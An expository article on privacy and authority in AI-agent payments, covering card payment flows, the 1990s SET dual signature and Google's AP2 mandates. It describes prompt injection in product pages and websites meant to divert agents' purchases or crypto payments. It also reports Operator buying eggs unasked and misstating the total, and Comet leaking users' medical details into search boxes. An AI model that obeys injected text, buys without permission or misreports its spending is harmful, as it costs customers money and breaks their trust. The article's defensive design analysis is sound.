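# Limiting what an AI agent with payment authority can observe and authorise

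## The parties to a purchase and what each needs to know

An AI agent with payment authority is a program, built around a large language model, that can buy goods or transfer money for a person or company. It searches for products, compares offers, fills a basket and, if its owner permits, pays. This field is called agentic commerce. The agent handles information (what the customer is buying, for whom and with which card) and has authority (how much it may spend, at which shop and until when). Designers of agent payment systems try to give each party to a purchase, and each part of the agent, only the information and authority its task requires.

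*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agentic commerce, distinguishes four levels of agent authority, from lowest to highest. At the first, the agent gives advice and a person does the buying. At the second, the agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and a person decides the exceptions. At the third, it transacts freely within a policy, and people review the results from time to time. At the fourth, people set goals and do not review individual transactions. Most shoppers seem to want one of the lower levels. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

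### An ordinary card payment

Card payments already divide knowledge among several parties, which makes them a useful baseline. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the OCC, a US bank regulator, lists four: the cardholder, the merchant, the acquirer (the bank that contracts with the merchant to settle its card sales) and the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. Acquirers often hire other firms for the technical work, so "payment processor" usually means whichever firm submits the payment for the merchant.

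The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* gives the sequence, and an online purchase follows it like this:

1. The shop's site shows the total and the customer enters the card details. The shop now has the basket, the delivery address and, if it runs its own payment form, the card number.
2. The shop's system sends the amount and the card details to the payment processor, which has no use for the basket.
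3. The processor passes the request through the card network to the issuer. Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* lists what the network obtains: the account number, the merchant's name and location, the date and the total. It generally does not need the cardholder's name.
4. The issuer checks that the account has enough funds or credit and approves or declines. Its answer travels back through the network to the shop. The issuer knows exactly who the customer is, and it now also knows the shop and the total. For some purchases it asks the customer for a one-time code on a page of its own, so that the shop never sees the code.
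5. The shop later sends in a batch of approved sales, usually a day's worth, and the money moves from the issuer through the network and the processor to the shop.

The shop generally knows what was bought and the banks know about the payment, but there are exceptions. Mastercard may also collect details of the items purchased when it works on fraud or disputes. A network that also runs the checkout can learn more. Mastercard's *Privacy Notice*, which covers the Click to Pay checkout service, lists shipping addresses and a description of the items among the data collected. On networks such as American Express, the issuer and the acquirer are the same company.

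When a customer disputes a credit card charge, the issuer needs more information about the purchase. It gives the customer a temporary credit and asks the merchant for documents that authenticate the sale. If the issuer upholds the dispute, the merchant loses the money, which is called a charge-back. The OCC sorts charge-backs into technical faults, clerical errors, goods that never arrived as promised, and fraud, which includes cases where the customer denies having authorised the purchase. An agent's purchase fits the fraud category badly because the customer did authorise something, and it is still contested who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

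### What changes when an agent buys

The designers of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) point out that existing payment systems tie authentication, authorisation and liability to the customer's direct involvement. With a shopping agent, the customer says in plain language what they want. The agent then visits merchants, assembles the order and asks a credential provider (the wallet, bank or service that holds the customer's payment details) for a payment method. The merchant, processor, network and issuer do much the same work as before, but they now act on what the agent sends them.

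The agent reads text that strangers wrote, such as product descriptions, reviews and search results. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. David C's December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this is hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by telling the database which part of its input is command and which part is data. A language model has no such division; it receives one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

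David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A product page could just as easily include hidden text saying that the customer wanted the more expensive version. Blocking known attack phrases helps little, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem, and advises builders to use ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had already found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

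Mao and colleagues study how this kind of fault spreads. They list the layers of an agent payment system, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of funds and settlement, and ask of each ordered pair whether a compromise of the first layer could cause harm at the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They find 12 such paths, a few of which they mark as more speculative. In shopping, for example, the issuer checks the account, the balance and the signs of card theft, but these checks can all pass even if hidden text has caused the agent to choose the wrong item. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* accordingly classes the agent as a potential attacker, even though it works for the customer.

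### Observing and authorising

Limiting what a party or program in this chain can observe does not limit what it can authorise, or vice versa, so the two need to be considered separately. Everyday phrases such as "the agent has my card" conflate them.

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025). Operator bought a dozen for $13.19 through Instacart, a grocery delivery service where Fowler had a card on file. A tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler had never asked it to buy anything, and Operator then gave him a wrong total of $19.68.

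When Operator needed a password, it handed the browser to Fowler and stopped recording while he typed. This limited what Operator could observe but not what it could spend, because an agent can buy through a logged-in account with a saved card without ever seeing the card number. OpenAI had also designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and admitted that it had failed to ask. In its reply, the company mentioned ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking for user input", which suggests that the decision to ask lay at least partly with the model. AARP later quoted OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT asks permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". The reliability of that assurance depends on whether separate code enforces the request for permission or the model decides when to ask.

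In the opposite case, an agent has a limit of $5 per payment that it cannot alter. A clinic has it order a ten-cent report on a patient's medication, and it pays through x402, a protocol for small payments between programs on the web. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) explains that each payment carries three text fields: the web address of the thing bought, a description and a reason. These fields go in plain text to the seller's server and to the facilitator, the service that settles the payment, before any money moves. The protocol does not restrict their content. If the agent has written the patient's name and the drug into them, two outside companies receive that medical information even though the payment is within the $5 limit.

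Stantchev's remedy combines a spending check with a separate filter that removes personal data. On 2,000 synthetic payment records, 300 of them medical, the filter's recommended setting had a precision of 0.972, meaning that about 97% of what it flagged was personal data. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of identifiers found, was 0.898. Together, these figures imply that the filter missed about 17% of the planted identifiers.

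Information can also leak when no payment is made, so a spending limit does not prevent it. *SPILLage* (2026) gave three commercial agents ten shopping prompts full of personal background. Brave's agent and ChatGPT Atlas typed short queries such as "glucose test strips bulk". Perplexity's Comet several times pasted large parts of the user's conversation, including trauma history and medication, into other companies' search boxes. Ten prompts is a small test, but two of the three agents did not overshare in it, so leaks like Comet's are avoidable when an agent shops.

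Under the security principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. An agent comparing egg prices does not need an account with a saved card, and a facilitator settling a ten-cent payment does not need the name of a drug. David C relays a stricter version for language models, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. A shopping agent reading a merchant's page should therefore have no more power over the customer's money than the merchant has. Taken literally, this rule means that a model that browses the open web cannot also hold the power to pay. Another component has to hold that power, and the agent can only submit requests to it.

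### Hashes, signatures and payment tokens

Splitting information and authority in this way takes a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Hashing an order for one item at $199 produces a string of fixed length, and changing the price to $198 produces a completely different string. Nobody can compute the order back from the string. A bank can therefore hold the hash of an order it has never read, and later check that the order a merchant produces is the one the payment was for. However, a shop's catalogue is finite, so a curious party could hash every plausible order until one matched. AP2 guards against this by having the merchant sign the order with a method that mixes in fresh random data, and by hashing the signed version.

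A signer produces a digital signature by combining a private key with a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature is good evidence of who approved what, but not of whether the signer read the text carefully or whether a misled agent drafted it. AP2 therefore has the customer approve on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it.

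A payment token is a substitute for a card number. *The What, Why and How of EMV Payment Tokenisation*, published by EMVCo, which maintains the card industry's token standard, describes tokens that work only at one merchant, on one device or for one type of transaction. The token passes through the payment networks as a card number would, and according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?*, the merchant never sees the number behind it. The Council also requires a code that changes with each transaction, or some other enforced restriction on use, so that a copied token is not enough to pay with. Tokens reduce what the merchant can observe and what a thief can authorise, but they do not prevent the agent from buying the wrong item at a permitted merchant.

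### A purchase for $199

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy an item for at most $200, from a named shop, within an hour. The agent finds it there for $199 and buys it in time. The purchase is within the limits on amount, seller and time, but some party other than the agent has to check that, because an agent that has been misled by a hidden instruction may misjudge or ignore the limits.

No party needs to know everything about a purchase. The merchant, for example, has to know the $199 price but should not learn the $200 spending limit, because a shop that knows the limit has little reason to offer a price much below it. Counting only what is needed to fill the order and approve the payment, each party's needs are as follows.

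| Party | Items | Address | Card number | Amount | Seller | Customer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Yes | Only to get a delivery price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant | Yes | Yes, to deliver | No, a token will do | Yes | Yes | Proof that the order is authorised, not the $200 ceiling |
| Credential provider | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the limits on payment |
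| Payment processor | No | No | No, a token will do | Yes | Yes | Proof that the payment belongs to this order |
| Card network and issuer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the limits on payment, if they check them |

The shopping agent needs nearly all the information listed in the table, and it also reads text written by strangers. Withholding the card number is comparatively easy because the agent doesn't need it to shop. However, the agent does need to know the items and the instructions, so it can still leak those.

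Some of the entries under items and address are debatable. Fraud departments want more information than the payment itself requires. For instance, the current version of the one-time-code check lets a merchant send the issuer mailing addresses and transaction history, so the issuer can decide which customers to challenge. If the customer later disputes the $199 charge, the issuer has to find out what the customer ordered and which limits the customer set, though it didn't need to know about the item to approve the payment. A workable design therefore has to hide the order from the issuer at the time of purchase but still let someone prove its contents months later.

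## The SET standard of the 1990s: the shop does not see the card, the bank does not see the order

Visa and Mastercard included a design of this kind in Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a standard for card payments over the internet. They had been working on competing specifications. On 1 February 1996 they announced a joint one, developed with Microsoft, IBM, Netscape and others, according to American Banker's *An Introduction to SET and Its Properties*. The journalist Jessica Twentyman dates the first draft to June 1996, and the companies published version 1.0 in mid-1997.

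Web shops already had SSL, which encrypts the connection between a customer's browser and the shop. This keeps eavesdroppers out, but the shop still receives the card number. Bella, Massacci and Paulson (2005), in *Verifying the SET Purchase Protocols*, point out that SSL protects only against dishonest outsiders. The customer has to trust every shop not to misuse or lose the number, and the shop has to trust that the customer owns the card and won't later deny the purchase.

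SET was meant to remove the need for both kinds of trust. A wallet program on the customer's computer encrypted the card details so that only the payment gateway could read them. The gateway, a server acting for the merchant's bank, did the payment processor's job. It received the merchant's identity and the amount, but no description of what the customer was buying. Customers and merchants identified themselves with certificates, in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular holder.

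### The dual signature

The wallet sends order information (OI) meant for the merchant and payment information (PI) meant for the gateway. Signing each document separately is not enough, because nothing would tie one to the other. As Stallings (2000) explains in *The SET Standard & E-Commerce*, a merchant that got hold of another signed order from the same customer could claim that the payment was for that order, and both signatures would be genuine.

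SET's answer was the dual signature, which the wallet produces as follows:

1. It hashes each document separately, which gives H(PI) and H(OI).
2. It joins the two hashes end to end and hashes the result. This gives H(H(PI) || H(OI)), where || stands for joining.
3. It signs that final hash with the customer's private key.

The wallet sends everything to the merchant, including a copy of the PI that it has encrypted for the gateway. The merchant cannot open this copy and passes it on. In the $199 purchase, the two sides end up with the following:

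| | Merchant | Payment gateway |
|---|---|---|
| OI (the order) | In full | Only H(OI) |
| PI (card number, $199, the merchant's name) | Only H(PI), and the encrypted copy | In full |
| Dual signature | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's public key | Yes | Yes |

To verify the signature, the merchant hashes the OI, joins the result to the H(PI) it received, and hashes the pair. It then uses the customer's public key to check that the customer signed this value. The gateway does the same with the PI and the H(OI) it received. Each can confirm that the customer signed this order together with this payment, although each has read only one of the two.

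Now suppose the shop ships a cheaper item and, when the customer complains, produces an old signed order for that item. An adjudicator hashes the old order, joins the result to H(PI), which the gateway can supply from the payment it processed, and hashes the combination. The result does not match the hash the customer signed for this payment. The customer's own copy of the order does match, so the $199 was for that order. To pass the check, the shop would have to find a different order with the same hash, which Stallings considers infeasible. The adjudicator needs only H(PI), not the card number. SET supplied this evidence but left the parties to settle disputes outside the protocol.

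Bella and colleagues spent about six person-years analysing SET with Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. They proved that an attacker can learn a registered customer's card number only if the customer has sent a purchase request involving a compromised gateway. They also found that the dual signature does not cover the gateway's identity, so a merchant working with one gateway could send the payment through another without the customer's knowledge. Including the gateway's name in what the customer signs would fix this.

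No signature can stop the merchant and the gateway from secretly exchanging the OI and the PI. To prevent that, SET relied on privacy law, commercial self-interest, and certificates that would identify anyone caught doing it.

### Guessing the order from its hash

The gateway also receives a second hash, of just the order description and the price. The customer sends one copy inside the encrypted PI, and the merchant sends another under its own signature. If the two match, the gateway has confirmed, without reading the description, that the customer and the merchant agree on the goods and the price.

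In the simplified version of SET that Bella and colleagues analysed, this hash contains nothing random, so the gateway could find the order by working through the shop's catalogue, as described earlier. The gateway also knows the price, so it would only have to try the $199 items. Even for a shop with 10,000 products, an ordinary computer would finish in well under a second. Orders with several items would take longer, but many orders are short. H(OI) is harder to attack this way because the OI includes random numbers that the customer and merchant exchange but do not send to the gateway.

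The full SET specification protected the order description with a salt, a random number mixed into the data before hashing. The wallet generated a new salt for each order and gave it to the merchant but not to the gateway. A gateway that guessed the right item could not confirm the guess without the salt, which had far too many possible values to try. In a dispute, the merchant or the customer could reveal the description and the salt so that anyone could recompute the hash.

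### Whether the card number stayed hidden

SET allowed the gateway to send the card number back to the merchant. *A Formal Specification of Requirements for Payment Transactions in the SET Protocol* (Meadows and Syverson, 1998) lists this as an option that depended on the gateway's policy. The gateway never sent the PANSecret, a secret number from the customer's registration that helped to prove who was paying.

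Returning the card number to the merchant was risky because SET also let customers without certificates make unsigned purchases. A dishonest merchant could use a returned number to impersonate the customer in such a purchase. Meadows and Syverson therefore assumed in their analysis that no gateway would both return a card's number and accept unsigned purchases on that card. The secrecy proof by Bella and colleagues does not cover this risk, since the gateway's reply in their model contains only transaction identifiers, the amount and an authorisation code.

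How often gateways returned the card number to merchants is less clear. Lynn Wheeler, who worked at the payment processor First Data, argued in a mailing-list post that SET was never meant to hide the number from them (Wheeler (2001), in *[FYI] Did Encryption Empower These Terrorists?*). Merchants needed it for disputes, because the notice from the customer's bank identified a purchase only by card number, date and amount. In an earlier post, Wheeler (2001), in *non-repudiation, was Re*, relayed a stronger claim from one of Visa's SET staff that the gateway always returned the number to a valid merchant. In the same thread, Eric Rescorla (2001) objected that at least one mode of SET kept the number from merchants.

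Wheeler's "always" is second-hand and goes further than the option Meadows and Syverson describe. Still, because that option existed, encryption hid the card number only while it passed through the merchant's system, and the gateway controlled whether the merchant received it afterwards.

### Why SET failed

SET required every party to install something. Customers needed wallet software and, for signed purchases, a certificate. Merchants needed certificates for each card brand and software that worked with both the wallets and the gateway. Banks had to run gateways, arrange for certificates and handle support calls.

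*On your mark, get SET, wait!* (Roberts, 1998) describes an early trial in which Chase Manhattan gave SET wallets to 25 of its employees and had them shop at Wal-Mart. The bank found that products could comply with the standard and still fail to work together. A failed purchase might be the fault of the wallet, the merchant's software, the gateway or the customer's modem, and Chase had no good way to find out which. Its vice president for cardholder services, Leslie Wollin, said that SET would cost "a lot more" than expected. Each transaction needed eight to twelve cryptographic computations and could take up to 90 seconds.

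Merchants had some reason to put up with this, because the card companies planned to charge them the lower fees for in-store purchases. But Wal-Mart wanted customers to have wallets and certificates before it offered SET, and it planned to keep accepting SSL payments, so its customers had little reason to get a wallet. SSL was already widely used, and retailers had completed hundreds of thousands of purchases with it without a major breach.

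Compatibility remained a problem for years. IBM (2002) warned in the manual for its SET merchant software that merchants' banks had interpreted parts of the specification differently. A merchant had to ask its bank which of several profiles to use, and check periodically that the setting was still right. As late as November 2000, Stallings expected SET to become the standard way to pay by card online.

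Even where merchants used SET, the customer's signature did not reach the issuer. According to Wheeler, a SET message could be almost a hundred times the size of an ordinary card message, so the gateway checked the signature, discarded it and sent the issuer a flag indicating that it had been checked. Wheeler also recalled a Visa presentation about issuers receiving flagged transactions from merchants, gateways and banks that had no SET technology. This is one insider's recollection, but it points to a serious weakness, because the issuer handles the customer's dispute and had only another company's word that the customer had signed.

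Shops kept using SSL and took the card number themselves. Visa moved on to 3-D Secure, in which the card issuer checks the customer's identity, originally with a password and now with a one-time code. 3-D Secure doesn't require a wallet or a customer certificate, but it does not hide the card number from the shop.

A browser can also keep the card number from the shop without any special software. Enzo Michelangeli outlined one way in the message that Wheeler was answering. The shop sends the transaction details to the gateway, which returns a long random reference. The shop then redirects the customer to the gateway's own page to enter the card number, and the gateway uses the reference to match the card to the purchase. Payment pages hosted by processors now work in much the same way. Unlike in SET, the customer signs nothing that ties the payment to a particular order, and the gateway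 receives whatever order details the shop sends.

### The customer's own software

All of SET's guarantees depend on the wallet signing what the customer wants. Bella and colleagues could generally prove these guarantees only for parties that an attacker had not compromised, which excludes a customer whose wallet is under someone else's control. Trusting the wallet software was reasonable in the 1990s, though malware could compromise it. The wallet was an ordinary program, and a person read the product pages and chose what to buy.

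The customer and the merchant had to agree on the goods and the price before the first SET message, and the standard did not define how. Bella and colleagues could prove nothing if an attacker could interfere with that agreement and change the order from the outset. Their model therefore assumes that both parties record the same order at the same moment, without sending anything over the network.

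A shopping agent built on a language model works in this unprotected stage. Suppose hidden text on a product page leads the agent to pick the wrong $199 item, and the agent passes the order to a SET wallet that signs without asking the customer to confirm. The dual signature is valid, and both the merchant's and the gateway's checks succeed, because the customer's key did sign that order and that payment. If the agent holds the key itself, an attacker does not need to get past a separate wallet program.

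The signature then counts against the customer in a dispute, because it shows that the customer's key approved the wrong item. The merchant can use it as proof of having delivered what the customer ordered. Google's AP2 also uses a hash to link the order to the payment, but when the customer is present, it has the customer approve the final order on a trusted surface.

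## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: separate mandates for order and payment

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025, nearly thirty years after Visa and Mastercard announced SET. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Like SET, AP2 gives the order to the merchant and the payment details to the payment companies, and links the two with a hash. But AP2's designers had to plan for a language model that chooses the goods and carries the messages.

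The first version, 0.1, focused on card payments that the customer approves at the time of purchase. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, with detailed rules for purchases made in the customer's absence. It also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer would keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is writing its own specifications for agent payments, based on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the working group responsible for these specifications. AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 in August 2026.

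AP2 covers only approval and payment. It leaves product search, baskets and delivery options to a separate commerce protocol, usually the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

### The agent as a potential attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, given the current state of agent security. The designers therefore treat every language model and agent in the system, not only the customer's, as a potential attacker. A merchant cannot rely on the agent's claim that the customer approved an order, and a credential provider cannot rely on its claim about the amount. Both need a document that the agent can pass on but cannot alter.

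AP2 divides the work among five roles:

| Role | What it has to check | May a language model handle its messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Nothing that the other parties rely on when the customer is present | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Trusted surface | That the customer has seen and approved the mandates | No |
| Merchant | That the customer approved the order as it now stands | Yes |
| Credential provider | That the payment mandate is valid, before it releases a token | Yes |
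| Payment processor | That the token is for this order | Yes |

The card network also checks the payment mandate when it issues the token. A merchant may use a chatbot to discuss the basket with the shopping agent, but AP2 requires every check to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. Hidden text might mislead the chatbot about an order, but it can't change the result of comparing two hashes. One company may hold several or all of these roles, in which case the separation depends on how that company runs its own systems.

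### A purchase with the customer present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* happens to use a $199 purchase as an example, a pair of gold women's sneakers in size 9. In the documentation the agent buys them while the customer is away. With the customer present, the same purchase goes like this:

1. The customer tells the shopping agent what to buy. The agent contacts the merchant and fills a basket.
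2. The merchant writes out the final order, which is one pair of sneakers for $199 with standard shipping and 30-day returns, and signs it. AP2's term for this signed order is the checkout.
3. The agent asks the credential provider for the customer's payment options and picks one. It receives a description such as "card ending in 4242".
4. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the order and a payment mandate for the $199, and passes both to the trusted surface.
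5. The trusted surface displays them. The customer looks over the sneakers, the price and the card, and approves with a fingerprint, for example. The surface signs both mandates and returns them to the agent. They are closed mandates, since they name one final order and one payment.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and creates a payment token. The credential provider may instead forward the mandate to the card network and get the token from there.
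7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant.
8. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current order. It then asks its payment processor to collect the money, and supplies the token and the hash of the checkout.
9. The processor verifies the payment mandate and checks that it carries the same hash. The charge goes to the issuer in the usual way, and the issuer can still ask the customer for a one-time code.
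10. The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant signs a checkout receipt for the agent.

Suppose hidden text takes control of the agent after the customer has approved. If the agent edits a mandate, the signature check fails. If it attaches the approved payment to another order, the hashes differ, and if it tries to pay another shop, the payment mandate names a different payee. The merchant can't change the terms either. If it raises the price to $205, the order's hash changes and the customer's approval no longer matches it.

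As with SET, these checks do not help if hidden text has already led the agent to the wrong sneakers, unless the customer notices the mistake in step 5. AP2 version 0.1 includes a similar case, in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red, the customer approves them anyway, and the signed mandate then counts against the customer.

The customer also has to see what the surface is signing. In one example in the documentation, the purchase of a $150 rabbit, the agent sends the customer's wallet a request with two parts. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, with the shop, the price and "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit", and the other contains the mandates for signing. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the contents of the mandates, but a wallet that displayed only the screen text could show the customer a rabbit and sign for something else. The wallet's code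 needs to read the item and price from the merchant's signed order, or compare the two parts before it asks for a fingerprint.

### Whose signature it is

The "customer's" signature can come from the customer's wallet or from the company that runs the shopping agent. In the user credential model, the wallet signs with the key for a digital credential that a bank or another issuer has given the customer. In the trusted agent provider model, the company shows the approval screen and signs with its own key, so the merchant and the credential provider rely on its assurance that the customer approved. SET's issuers similarly relied on the gateway when it sent them a flag instead of the signature.

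AP2 forbids the agent provider from letting its agent access this key or use it without the trusted surface. An outsider can't tell from a mandate whether the provider obeys that rule. The arrangement is simpler because customers don't need a credential in advance, whereas SET failed partly because they needed wallets and certificates. However, each merchant and credential provider must decide which agent providers to trust.

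AP2's designers note that when the customer is present, an ordinary checkout, in which the trusted surface communicates directly with the merchant, can often replace the AP2 flow. A customer who goes to the shop's own payment page can read the order there, and the agent carries nothing that needs protection. AP2 is more useful when the customer wants to stay in the agent's app or wants the agent to buy later without asking again.

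### One hash in two mandates

The two mandates for the sneakers contain the following:

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Merchant | Credential provider, network and payment processor |
| Goods | Gold sneakers, women's size 9, one pair | None |
| Seller | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | $199 | $199 |
| Payment method | None | Card ending in 4242 |
| Hash of the checkout | Yes | Yes, as the transaction ID |

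The merchant's signed order is a string of characters. Hashing it, normally with SHA-256, gives a short value that appears in both mandates. The processor can confirm that the payment is for that order by checking that the hash supplied by the merchant equals the transaction ID in the payment mandate. It cannot tell from the hash that the order is for sneakers. SET's dual signature served the same purpose with one signature over two hashes, whereas AP2 uses two signed documents that share a hash.

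An earlier version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates* required the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's complete response, including the merchant's signature, so whoever signed the mandate also signed the merchant's promise to supply the goods on those terms. In the August 2026 version, the merchant signs every checkout response, and the agent's platform verifies that signature before it shows the order to the customer.

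If the customer disputes the $199 payment months later, the issuer or another adjudicator collects both mandates and both receipts. The adjudicator hashes the merchant's signed order, checks that the hash appears in both mandates, and then checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the adjudicator knows which sneakers the $199 paid for, although the issuer did not need to know this when it approved the payment.

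Either the merchant or the shopping agent may give the adjudicator the checkout mandate, so at least one of them has to keep it. AP2 does not yet specify how long they must store it or how the adjudicator requests it. They need to store the exact string. A merchant that saves only "gold sneakers, $199" can't recreate the hash by signing the order again, because a new signature would normally be different.

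The shared hash shows which order a payment belongs to, but not that the two amounts match. *AP2 Human-Present*, issue 211 in AP2's GitHub repository, identified this problem in the sample code for the first version. The payment mandate could total $160 when the cart had a different total, and the purchase would go ahead unless the customer noticed the difference on the trusted surface. The issue called for the companies involved to compare the amounts automatically.

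Version 0.2 does not clearly require anyone to compare the order total with the total in the payment mandate. The merchant must check the order and the credential provider must check the payment mandate, but neither is required to compare the two totals. The processor must verify that the token is "appropriately scoped to the Checkout", which could be read to include the amount. It knows both the amount the merchant wants to charge and the amount in the payment mandate, so it is well placed to refuse a payment if they differ.

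### Selective disclosure

Separate mandates keep the order from the payment companies. AP2 also allows the agent to hide parts of a single mandate, using a format called SD-JWT. Suppose a customer has approved two shops, and the agent ends up buying from one of them. The shop that makes the sale has no need to know about the other. Selective disclosure works as follows:

1. The signing software takes each shop's details, adds a random salt and hashes them together. This gives H(salt, shop) for each shop.
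2. It writes the two hashes into the mandate in place of the shops' names, and signs the mandate.
3. It gives the agent the signed mandate, along with the names and salts.
4. At checkout, the agent sends the signed mandate and the name and salt of one shop only.
5. The shop hashes the name and salt, finds the result in the mandate, and knows that the customer approved it. The other hash tells it nothing.

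As in SET, the salt prevents guessing. In AP2's examples it is 128 bits long, which leaves about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values to try for each name. The shop can still count the hashes and infer that the customer approved one other seller. To prevent that, the trusted surface may add decoy hashes that correspond to nothing.

In the rabbit example, the customer's payment credential has four hidden fields and the wallet reveals three of them: the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier. Verifiable Intent uses the same technique. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as giving the merchant and the issuer different views of the customer's authorisation.

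AP2 lets the shopping agent decide which fields to reveal and requires it to reveal only what the recipient needs, even though the protocol's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. If the agent is misled, no other party can stop it from sending every name and salt it has. The signature prevents the agent from changing the customer's limits, but not from disclosing them. The company behind the agent could reduce this risk by having ordinary code, not the language model, choose the fields.

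### Guessing the basket from its hash

The payment companies receive the hash of the order, the seller and the amount, so a curious credential provider could try the same guessing attack as in SET.

The merchant's signature makes this harder, since the hash covers both the order and the signature, and the credential provider cannot sign its guess without the merchant's private key. It can, however, pose as a customer, put the same sneakers in a basket, ask the shop for a checkout, and hash the signed order it receives.

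Whether this works depends on the signature method. Ed25519, a common method, always gives the same signature for the same text and key. If the credential provider's basket produces exactly the same order text, the hash will match and confirm the guess. If forty products in the shop cost $199, forty requests would be enough to test them all. This is slower than the guessing attack on the simplified version of SET, which needs no contact with the shop, but a program could still do it easily.

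With ECDSA, another common method, the signature normally changes each time. The merchant's software turns the order into a number z and picks a secret random number k. It uses k to compute the first part of the signature, r, and then computes the second part:

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here d is the merchant's private key and n is a fixed public number. A new k gives a new r and s, so a second checkout for the same sneakers has a different signature and hash. So the credential provider can't confirm its guess even when it has found the right product.

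AP2 therefore requires merchants to sign the checkout with a method such as ECDSA, and rules out deterministic signatures such as Ed25519. The security page, however, allows a deterministic method if the merchant includes a salt in the order.

Specifying ECDSA is not enough, because ECDSA can also be deterministic. RFC 6979 (2013) describes how to calculate k from the private key and the message. Many programmers prefer this method because a faulty random number generator can produce the same k for two different orders, and anyone who sees both signatures can then calculate the merchant's private key. RFC 6979 avoids that danger, but signing the same order twice with the same key then gives the same signature, as with Ed25519.

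Read literally, AP2's ban on deterministic signatures also covers deterministic ECDSA. But a developer who follows the example and installs an ECDSA library may get the deterministic form without realising it. The recipient of a single checkout can't tell which form was used, since the label "ES256" in AP2's sample orders applies to both. An auditor could find out by having the shop sign the same text twice and comparing the signatures.

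Most shops probably have some protection already. The order for the sneakers includes an order number, and if the shop never uses a number twice, the credential provider cannot obtain the same text by requesting the same basket. But AP2 leaves the contents of the order to the commerce protocol, so a unique number isn't guaranteed. The safest rule would be to require a fresh random salt in every order, whichever signature method the merchant uses. This would add a few characters to each order.

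### What the other parties still learn

Even if nobody can guess the basket from its hash, the payment companies learn the seller, the amount, the card and the time. For a large shoe shop, this reveals little more than that someone probably bought shoes. A payment to a fertility clinic is revealing by itself, and so is a $199 payment to a shop with only one product at that price. The payment companies need the seller and the amount to do their jobs, so a better hash would not hide them.

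The payment mandate also has an optional field for risk data, which the trusted surface collects to help detect fraud. AP2 has no fixed list of what this field may contain. The processor needs to see the payment mandate, and one method suggested in AP2 is to put the mandate inside the token, which passes through the merchant. Unless the credential provider encrypts that part of the token, the merchant may be able to read the card's last four digits and the risk data.

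The shared hash also lets companies easily combine their records. If the merchant and the credential provider both keep the transaction ID, they can match the sneakers to the payment without comparing times and amounts. AP2 needs this link for disputes, but the cryptography doesn't prevent companies from using it for other purposes. The designers acknowledge that companies could share the mandates under other agreements, and treat this as outside the protocol's scope. SET had the same limitation.

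There is also commercial pressure to share more information. Version 0.1 of AP2 allowed issuers and networks to require extra details of the order or the customer's instructions by contract, with the customer's consent, for purposes such as fraud prevention. In autumn 2026, EMVCo asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the customer authorised. An issuer has good reason to want this, because if it could see that the customer had asked for red shoes, it might stop a mistaken purchase of blue ones. But the issuer would then learn about the goods at the time of purchase, which AP2's separate mandates are designed to prevent.

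The shopping agent receives more information than any other party. It has the customer's conversation, the basket, the payment options, the order and payment mandates, the token and the receipts. It may also have the delivery address, because the merchant often needs one to calculate the final price. AP2 withholds the full card number from the agent, but in most purchases only the agent directly receives both mandates. AP2 does not control what the agent types into a search box while it shops. Comet's leaks in the *SPILLage* tests happened at that stage, before a customer would have anything to sign.

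### Whether merchants should see the customer's intent

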